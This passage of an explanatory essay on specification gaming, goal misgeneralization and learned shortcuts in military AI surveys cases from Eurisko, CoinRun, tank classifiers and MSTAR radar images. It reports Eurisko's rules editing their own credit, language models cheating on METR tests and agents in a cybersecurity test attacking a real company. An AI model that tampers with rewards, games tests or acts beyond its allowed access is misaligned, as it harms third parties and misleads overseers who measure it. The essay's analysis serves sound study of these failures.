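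The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons. In a typical match, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire, and its opponent lost about 5 out of 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most ships also carried a single laser whose only use was to absorb damage. One tiny ship was so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If the fleet was losing, it could stay in the battle alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then in effect start again. The organisers banned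 repairs the following year, and Eurisko won with a new fleet of fast ships that mostly had no armour.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose purpose we use. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleet won it, so by his standard it wasn't gaming. He wrote that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" that might have little application to real naval design. The organisers, who had wanted something closer to a contest of plausible fleets, were chagrined. If a navy had used the same rulebook to choose real ships, it would have ended up with crews of 101 for no reason that applied at sea. That would clearly have been gaming, even though the fleet and its score were the same.

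People also disagree about how much of this Eurisko did. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, but said the program had come up with all the innovative designs. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks it likely that Lenat was the real winner and Eurisko simply his tool. That would make Eurisko poor evidence about autonomous discovery, but it would still show that intensive search through a set of combat rules tends to find where the rules differ from real combat.

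A less ambiguous case of gaming occurred inside the program. Eurisko scored its own rules of thumb by how useful they had been. According to the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, some rules gained credit for important results by editing them, and Lenat responded by making the program's core unmodifiable. The edits didn't help Lenat win anything. Researchers call this kind of gaming reward tampering, because the system interferes with the process that produces the reward, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

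### Ramming, shooting team-mates and flying too low

A reward for destroying an enemy aircraft also rewards ramming it, unless the designers rule that out. At least one air-combat reward does so by withholding credit for kills made by collision. This is evidence that its designers foresaw the problem, but it doesn't show that an agent ever rammed another aircraft. Whether ramming defeats the purpose depends on the weapon, since it would be a disaster for a crewed fighter but many small interceptor drones are designed to ram their targets.

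The same essay on the tank legend quotes a report about agents that learned to play a version of the shooting game Quake in teams. In one test they exploited a bug that let players speed up a team-mate by shooting them in the back. This was an ingenious success if the purpose was to win the game, but it was gaming if the purpose was to learn teamwork that would be useful outside it. A designer who cared about friendly fire would have had to penalize it in the reward. The reward imagined in the 2023 story of a simulated drone that killed its operator has a similar omission.

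The AlphaDogfight Trials are harder to classify. Agents from Heron Systems, which won the contest, often flew below the altitude floor. Doing so lost the match, so it didn't help them score well. The simplest explanation is lack of skill. The agents may have misjudged their dives, which would make this a capability failure.

There are at least two other possibilities. The agents might have been gaming Heron's training reward if a good enough shot outweighed the penalty for flying too low, as it did in Pope and colleagues' reward. Or the dives may have been a reasonable gamble that won more matches than it lost, in which case Heron might have been content with them.

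To find out whether the agents were gaming the reward or making mistakes, somebody would have to replay the dives from the same starting positions, make the aircraft pull out earlier, and compare the results. The agents were gaming the reward if the dives earned more training reward but lost more matches, and making mistakes if the dives did worse on both measures. Heron's overall victory is some evidence that its agent wasn't generally incompetent, but an agent can be excellent at shooting and still bad at judging when to pull up.

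### Cheating by current language models

Specification gaming now makes it difficult to measure what the most capable AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each one, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR does not regard these figures as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

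The range is still informative, because it would be narrow if the model rarely cheated or if cheating rarely changed the outcome. A test score is a proxy for ability, just as an intercept count is a proxy for protection. Military buyers who rely on a score need to know whether the testers counted tasks the model cheated on as successes.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

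### From simulators to weapons in the field

None of these cases involved a weapon in service, and they don't show how often gaming occurs in one. Sixteen of the 26 accounts in Dharna and colleagues are new and come directly from the scientists involved, which makes them much better evidence than folklore. But the collection includes them because they were surprising, and there is no count of the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Pan and colleagues' five out of nine is closer to a rate, although they chose the proxies themselves to study the problem.

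The particular exploits don't transfer to weapons. They depended on a lagoon with reappearing targets or on shields that grow back, and a flight simulator will have different flaws. Most learned parts now used in combat are image recognisers, which aren't trained by rewarding their actions. CycleGAN shows that image networks can game an objective too, but its objective was unusual, and a network that labels trucks has no obvious place to hide the answer.

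A clean record in a simulator is also weak evidence. Lenat (1983) pointed out in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that a program learning from a simulation can discover only what the simulation contains. In a simulator built on Newton's physics, it can rediscover Newton's laws but never relativity. The early Air Combat Evolution simulations had the same limitation. No airframe could break in them, so they could not reveal that the reward also ignored airframe damage.

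Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, regard learning to dogfight in real aircraft as impossible, so they built a more realistic simulator. Their agent has one missile. To lock on, it must keep the opponent within a set distance and within 15 degrees of its own direction of flight for five seconds. It succeeded in up to 100% of attempts, but the opponent always started from the same position and either flew straight, weaved or circled. A policy that had learned to exploit those three patterns could score as well as one that had learned to dogfight, and telling them apart would require testing against a different opponent.

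Specification gaming also occurs in physical hardware. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One design got a nearly perfect score, but when they examined its output, they found that it was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, rather than generating a stable signal. The amplified signals happened to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second that the test sampled. The circuit scored well without exploiting a software bug, because the scoring rule didn't test where the signal came from. A weapon trained or tuned on a real test range could exploit a similar gap in its scoring rule.

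## Goal misgeneralization: the wrong goal learned from a correct objective

A system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, known as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning.

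In Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent trains on a reward R, and then some aspect of its environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. To make "capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many candidate rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what it observes without aiming at anything, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths,

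p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that paths leading straight to the goal's former location were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is more useful for clarifying the concept than for investigating a drone.

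Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. A model is capable of a task in a setting if a little extra training or prompting would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without extra help. The definition does not require rewards or paths.

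Specification gaming involves wrong feedback, whereas goal misgeneralization involves correct feedback that is consistent with more than one goal. The two can usually be distinguished by score. The boat that circled in CoastRunners had an excellent score, but a system with a misgeneralized goal would score badly in the new situation if its score were still measured.

Capability failures and goal misgeneralization both produce low scores, and Shah and colleagues show the difference with a single agent. The agent is rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it does not know. In training, a second bot that knows the order often leads the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the guide with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered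 around the obstacles and followed it, losing points and doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still navigate but had learned to follow the guide.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

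Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 game levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to a random place that the agents could reach, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, since it gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward on every training level, and "move right" was apparently easier to learn.

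Much of this misgeneralization is hard to see from the agent's score. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but mostly because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues ran a similar check by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin.

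When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. Without this change, training on 100,000 levels with different obstacles and layouts did not prevent the failure, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

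"Move right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

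In another of their experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time. This was not obviously wrong, because nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. It counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agents to seek the line's shape rather than its colour.

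### A drone that follows columns

Suppose engineers train a patrol drone in a simulator to follow armed vehicles. Each scene contains one group of vehicles. The drone earns 1 point if it follows an armed group or leaves an unarmed group alone, and 0 otherwise, so the scoring matches what the engineers want. In training, however, armed groups always travel in a column and unarmed groups never do. In use, the drone comes across 100 columns, 40 of which are aid convoys.

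| Learned rule | Score in training | Armed columns followed in use | Aid convoys followed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow armed vehicles | 100% | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Follow columns | 100% | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

The armed rule scores no higher in training than the column rule. Langosco and colleagues expect training to find whichever proxy is easier to learn, for example because it uses simpler features. From high up, a column looks like a row of evenly spaced shapes, while a gun on the back of a truck may cover only a few pixels. The drone could therefore plausibly learn the column rule, and once that rule scores 100%, changing it cannot raise the reward.

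The drone that follows columns still has every skill the engineers wanted. It can find an aid convoy again after the trucks pass under trees, so it is more dangerous to the convoy than a drone that loses its target. Its score on the engineers' reward would fall to 60% on these columns, but nobody calculates that reward when the drone flies over a real road.

The two definitions can classify this drone's failure differently. If its camera is too coarse to show guns, no amount of tuning would make it follow only armed vehicles, so Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. It would still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the drone earns a low reward while behaving in a goal-directed way. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful to an investigator here, because it separates failures that need a better camera from those that need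 better training scenes.

### How many aid convoys training would need

If the camera is good enough, the obvious fix is to add aid convoys to the training scenes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few may not be enough. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour, and scale the rewards so that no situation is worth more than 1. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other situations, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training produces a policy whose average score is within some small margin ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy falls within that margin, so training can produce it.

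With aid convoys in 1% of scenes, the column rule scores 99%. Engineers who are happy with 99% could easily ship it.

The theorem shows only that this can happen, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments in which a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share, but about 1% was enough in a third task, in which the cheese usually lay on a dish. These results and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that there is no standard figure for weapons engineers to use.

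They also tested training based on regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the policy's actual score. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the policy on them. If the drone follows columns, its regret is highest on aid convoys, so it would see many more of them in training. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

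This is promising, but it didn't always work. In the keys-and-chests task, one method that had to estimate regret from experience did worse than standard training. A program that only replays existing levels also cannot find an aid convoy if the simulator never produces one, and when a convoy does appear, somebody still has to score it correctly.

### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents behave coherently outside training. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that, for 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach first more often.

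Agents in these mazes relied more on shape than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the line. It is therefore hard to predict from one experiment which proxy the next system will learn. Brown and Young also trained most of their agents in two stages with different targets, and found that the first goal still influenced behaviour after the second stage. If weapons behave the same way, retraining the drone on new scenes might not fully remove its preference for columns. Brown and Young call their setting a toy one, so their result is only a reason to check whether the preference remains after retraining.

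Work on robot arms is closer to practical use. The policies turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, and they learn from recorded demonstrations instead of reward. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), some policies went back to the location of the scene's original task even after the researchers changed the instruction. Others responded to the instruction but reached for the requested object's position in training instead of its current position. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that policies told to pick up another object in the scene mostly completed the original task. One apparently did so in at least 95% of attempts and almost never picked up the requested object.

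*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested robots that were asked to pick up an object that wasn't there. The robots showed "almost unconditional grasping behavior", picking up whatever was in front of them. A drone that had learned to attack trucks in the same way would hit something else when there was no truck on the road.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes its results with the word "shortcut" rather than "goal misgeneralization." The arms move competently to the wrong place, so the results seem to fit Shah and colleagues' definition if a little tuning would make the robots reach for the right object. The results don't fit Langosco and colleagues' definition as written, because the robots had no training reward.

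All of this is still laboratory work. InstructGPT is perhaps the closest to a product of Shah and colleagues' examples. OpenAI trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to give informative answers because few of its training questions were harmful. However, OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If they preferred answers like this one, the feedback was at fault and the goal had not misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

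An investigator of a failed weapon would face the same difficulty and would need the training records as well as the network. Most published demonstrations still come from experiments, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to produce the failure. Such demonstrations are good evidence that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they show very little about how often it does. Their agent that followed the wrong guide is more informative than most because nobody had built it to fail.

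### The Soviet anti-tank dogs

Animals can apparently learn the wrong goal too. During the Second World War, the Soviet army used dogs to carry mines under German tanks. Trainers kept the dogs hungry and taught them to run under tanks by putting food there. According to a popular story, the dogs had trained with diesel-powered Soviet tanks, so in battle they followed the familiar smell to Soviet tanks instead of running to German ones, which burned petrol.

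The evidence for this is poor. The story comes mainly from popular books about the war's weapons, published decades later. Accounts of the training also conflict, with some describing silent, stationary tanks and others describing running engines and blank gunfire. The fuel explanation is doubtful because most Soviet tanks when Germany invaded were older types, such as the T-26, that also ran on petrol.

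According to accounts of the first group sent to the front, in 1941, four of the 30 dogs set off their mines near German tanks, and six ran back and exploded in the Soviet trenches. Gunfire had frightened many of the dogs, and others would not go under a moving tank. This behaviour looks more like a capability failure than a wrong goal. The programme's overall success is also uncertain, since many Russian historians regard the Soviet claim of about 300 damaged tanks as propaganda.

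Even if the story about the smell is true, it is a messy example of goal misgeneralization. The trainers fed the dogs for running under Soviet tanks, which they did not want the dogs to do in battle, so the feedback itself arguably taught the wrong target. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin was the right thing to reward wherever it was. The example would be cleaner if the trainers had used captured German tanks, all of them parked, and the dogs had then run under anything parked.

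### Is it only distribution shift?

Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of the ways in which systems fail to generalise. It can look like a new name for an old problem because engineers have long known that systems get things wrong when they meet something that was not in their training data.

A distribution shift does not by itself determine what a system will do. The agent with the spheres got stuck under one shift, earning roughly no points, and followed the wrong guide under the other, losing points continually. Similarly, one shift could leave an armed drone flying aimlessly, while another could lead it to find every aid convoy in its area.

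The shift can also arise in an unchanged environment when the agent runs for longer than it did in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields to protect itself. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields it no longer needed instead of concentrating on apples. A drone trained only on the opening minutes of a battle could have a similar problem once it had destroyed the air defences.

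The objection is right that both kinds of failure require more varied training data. The label matters because engineers can use it to decide which data to add. More levels with the coin on the right would not have helped the CoinRun agent, just as more armed columns would not help the drone.

### Can a classifier have a goal?

It seems odd to say that a classifier pursues a goal, since it only labels what it is shown and doesn't plan or move. Langosco and colleagues give this objection some support, because they think capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. They also define goal misgeneralization formally in terms of rewards and paths, which a classifier doesn't have.

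Shah and colleagues also apply the term goal misgeneralization to classifiers. Their definition requires only that a model's behaviour can be viewed as doing some other task well, not that the model has a desire or an internal representation of a goal. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and they interpret its goal as detecting rulers. They also describe a language model whose prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as "j + o − 6" by asking the user for each unknown value. Given "6 + 2", which had no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned from the examples, with no reward involved, to ask at least one question first.

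Under such a loose definition, any behaviour could count as pursuing a goal. A network that fails in fog could be said to have the goal of producing those wrong labels. Shah and colleagues guard against this by choosing examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. This criterion includes a network that detects rulers but excludes one that produces scattered wrong labels in fog.

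In weapons, much of the disagreement over whether to call a learned shortcut a goal goes away once the classifier is connected to something that moves. If a network on its own labels every vehicle column "armed", it has learned a shortcut, and calling this a goal adds little. But if steering software keeps a drone pointed at whatever the network labels "armed", the drone follows aid convoys around corners. The drone as a whole then competently pursues something its designers did not want, even though an engineer wrote the steering by hand and only the choice of target came from training. The same applies to classifiers that rely on the background of a picture instead of the vehicle in it.

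### Can behaviour show which goal a system learned?

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues give a toy example in which an assistant learns to book flights by studying two of a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. Weights of −5, +2 and +1 fit both choices equally well, but an assistant that learned them would look for expensive night flights. Likewise, the drone's rule might be "follow columns", "follow evenly spaced vehicles" or "follow groups of more than three", and the 40 aid convoys could fit all three.

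Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can be certain to produce an honest question-answering system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports what it believes and one that predicts what its human evaluators will accept can give the same answers throughout training, because their answers differ only on questions the evaluators would get wrong. Training a drone on human judgements about video could similarly fail to distinguish "armed" from "looks armed to the person watching".

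The objection is right that behaviour cannot prove which goal a system has learned, but behaviour can rule a goal out. A drone that can see guns and still follows all 40 aid convoys has not learned the armed rule. An army could ground the drone on that basis without knowing which other rule it had learned. Its engineers would need to know which, because the rival rules lead to different mistakes, and they could find out by designing tests that separate the rules, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. Brown and Young's result also suggests that describing an agent by its preferences can predict choices nobody has tested yet, at least in simple mazes.

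Engineers can also inspect the system's internals as well as its behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization using a policy that is a decision tree, a series of explicit tests that a person can read. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner of a small grid, and the lava is always in the same place. A reader can check whether the tree's tests refer to the goal or only to positions on the grid. This is much harder when the policy's input is a drone's video, because a test on a single pixel gives almost no information about whether a truck is armed.

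## The tank-classifier story and its measured counterpart

The most famous example of a learned shortcut in military equipment is a story about tanks that is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained a network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half, which it classified without error. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Someone then noticed that the original tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

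The researchers in the story sensibly hold back half of their photographs for testing. A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs, and a test on new ones would reveal that. But the held-back photographs were taken on the same cloudy and sunny days, so a network that measured only brightness would also pass. In the Pentagon's photographs, the weather was presumably unrelated to whether a tank was present, so such a network would be right about half the time, as if it were guessing.

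As with the drone that looked for roads, nobody could have identified the problem from the error rate alone. They would have had to check whether the errors varied with the weather.

### Tanks in aerial photographs, 1960 to 1992

Researchers were already training machines on military photographs in the early 1960s. According to Dobson's *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*, a laboratory in Buffalo used US Navy money to build the Mark I Perceptron, a physical machine that ran an early neural network, and used it to interpret reconnaissance photographs.

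In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) described a system they had developed at the Philco Corporation to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. It first made small decisions about local areas of a picture, then combined them. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method recognised tanks well enough for the Army agency sponsoring the work to classify the final reports, so his team could not publish the results. Their promised funding then went to a group working on an optical method.

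*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects more than twenty versions of the story and points out that neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure. Kanal's team had also considered brightness. A 1962 study from the same project recommended a filter that removes a picture's absolute brightness and keeps its edges, and the 1964 system apparently used one. Such a filter would have made it hard for the system to learn the weather, even if the weather had differed between pictures with and without tanks.

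The story's detail about sunny and cloudy days seems to come from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013, he told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had often repeated the story, that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, when he was working on machine vision. The speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

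On this account, Fredkin saw a difference in brightness and suggested that the network was using it. He did not claim that anyone had checked. He was also recalling a question he had asked from the audience fifty years earlier.

The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus had apparently begun telling the story by 1991, when a similar version appeared in a BBC documentary. In 1992, he and his brother Stuart printed it in an article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, where they called it a legend. Hubert's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, from the same year, repeats the passage almost word for word but without the word "legend", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in his 2015 blog post *Detecting Tanks*. Neither the article nor the book cites a source. The first edition of the book, from 1972, does not contain the story.

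Later versions of the story changed many of the details. In Fredkin's recollection and both of the 1992 texts, the tanks are in the sun. Fraser (1998), a web page, put them under cloud, as many later versions do. It already included the 200 photographs and the suspicious Pentagon. In another version, the network learned the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. In another, somebody had developed two rolls of film differently.

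In some versions of the story, the network was supposed to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in others, real tanks from plywood ones. A 2002 university lecture set the story in the Gulf War and described robot tanks firing wildly on hazy days. One man remembered a version about pigeons that he heard in 1984. A computing textbook presented the tank story as an actual US military project.

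### Branwen's reconstruction

Branwen calls the story an urban legend mainly because no version can be traced to an original document. Writers cite only Dreyfus or one another. The story also has other features typical of urban legends: contradictions, a neat moral, unnamed people and spread by word of mouth. Kaufman adds that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to correct the record, and that the story is suspect because listeners enjoy feeling cleverer than the experts.

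Kaufman had also assumed that the events, if real, happened only five to ten years before 1992, so he found it odd that the earliest tellers were already calling them a legend. He withdrew that point in 2017, after a reader showed him Kanal and Randall's paper.

The lack of records is weaker evidence against the story than it would be for a civilian project, because the Army classified Kanal's reports. Branwen answers that other Army projects would have left spin-offs or declassified reports by now. That is reasonable, but it assumes that someone would have written down an embarrassing failure.

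Branwen then reconstructs how the story grew. Kanal and Randall presented their work with Fredkin in the audience. Fredkin asked about brightness, and nobody could answer on the spot. Somebody repeated the question as an anecdote, turning a possible flaw into an actual one. Secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from correcting the anecdote, so it spread, and tellers made up the missing details. Finally, a version reached Dreyfus, whose published account settled its form.

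The 1964 paper exists, the Dreyfus texts are publicly available, and Kanal himself described the secrecy. The evidence for Fredkin's question is his own recollection. The rest of the chain, including who repeated the question and how it reached Dreyfus, is conjecture.

The first step is the weakest, because Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the paper. His phrase "random net" also doesn't fit Kanal and Randall's work well. Kanal said their first level took overlapping patches of the image as input and they had estimated the weights statistically. Early perceptrons often had random connections between their layers, so Fredkin may have heard a talk about one of those.

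Fredkin may also have been questioning a different project. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a report the CIA has since released, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" and an "Adaptive Learning Program" among its contents. This work may have been related to the Philco work, which used similar vocabulary.

The story as people usually tell it almost certainly did not happen. An early network somewhere may have separated tank pictures by brightness, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

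A less famous story from the early days of neural networks is better attested. In 2011, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled that a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets. His friend checked and agreed that the perceptron was using them. Minsky told the tank story on the same occasion but gave no names, place or date for it.

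### Radar images with the vehicle blanked out

Researchers have known about a real shortcut in military target recognition for more than twenty years. It occurs in MSTAR, a public image collection that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Each image shows one of ten types of military vehicle, such as a T-72 tank or a ZIL-131 truck, in the middle of a patch of grassland. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

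*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much of this score a network could get without the vehicle in the image. Shaya trained and tested separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on different versions of the images. One copy received whole images, each cropped to 128 by 128 pixels. Another received these images with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A third received only the central 64 by 64 pixels, with everything else set to zero.

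The blanked square was the same size for every vehicle, so its outline could not indicate the vehicle's size. Shaya also masked each copy's training images the same way as its test images. Otherwise, a network could fail on a large black square simply because it had not been trained on any. Shaya repeated every run with three different random starting points.

The copy that saw whole images scored 99.1%. The copy that saw only the frame of ground scored 73.3%, while guessing among ten vehicles would score 10%. Shrinking the blanked square to 64 by 64 pixels left far more ground visible but raised the score only to 74.9%, so the useful information is not immediately beside the vehicle. The copy that saw only the central square scored 98.5%. The vehicle and its immediate surroundings are therefore enough for a high score, but a classifier can score fairly well without them.

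A long radar shadow might reach into the frame and give the network some information about the vehicle's shape, which could account for part of the 73.3%. But other researchers have separated the shadow from the ground and still found that the ground matters.

Shaya traces the effect to two papers from 2004 and 2005, in which Schumacher and co-authors showed that several recognition methods scored well by using ground that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone and got over 40% accuracy. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels influenced the answers of a network that was 97.6% accurate, and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles.

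The blanking experiment shows that a network can use the ground to identify the vehicle, but a network that sees the whole image might still ignore the ground. Belloni and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly with a trained classifier that was 98% accurate. When they removed the ground from the images, its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it got when they covered the vehicle. Some of that drop may reflect the strange appearance of the edited images.

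Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. For region i out of n regions, it is

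φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group of the other regions, including the empty group, and v(S) is the network's score for the correct label when it sees only the regions in S. With three regions, a region's contribution counts for a third when it comes first, a sixth when it follows either one of the others, and a third when it comes last. Suppose the ground raises the score by 6 when it comes first, by 3 after the vehicle, by 6 after the shadow and by 3 when it comes last. Its value is then 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 1, or 4.5. If the vehicle's value is 9 and the shadow's is 1.5, the ground accounts for 30% of the total.

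In eight networks tested on MSTAR, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50% and was larger than the vehicle's share in four. The network that relied most on the ground also had the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, so anyone choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have picked it.

The ground can reveal the type of vehicle because of how the radar crews collected the images. All the scenes were flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and water content of vegetation change how strongly it reflects radar. For each type of vehicle, the contrast between vehicle and ground was similar in the training and test images. Li and colleagues calculated this contrast in decibels by dividing the vehicle's average pixel value by the ground's, then multiplying the base-10 logarithm of the result by 20. A vehicle four times as bright as the ground therefore has a contrast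 of about 12 decibels.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the brightness of the ground so that every type of vehicle had a contrast drawn at random from the same narrow range. The networks relied on the ground less, which confirms that they had been using its relative brightness. The larger networks still used the ground, apparently because they had learned its texture. The brightness result is the closest researchers have come to confirming Fredkin's suggestion, although it concerns different images and much later networks.

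### What happened in new places

MSTAR is a small, old collection, and its weakness could have been peculiar to it. Shaya ran the same experiment on the newer ATRNet-STAR, using a square of 80 by 80 pixels centred on each vehicle. ATRNet-STAR has radar images of 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of scene, which its creators contrasted with MSTAR's single grass field. In the table, "familiar scenes" means that the training and test images came from the same places. "New scenes" means that the network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and was tested on images from factory, urban and woodland settings.

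| Images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Central square only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

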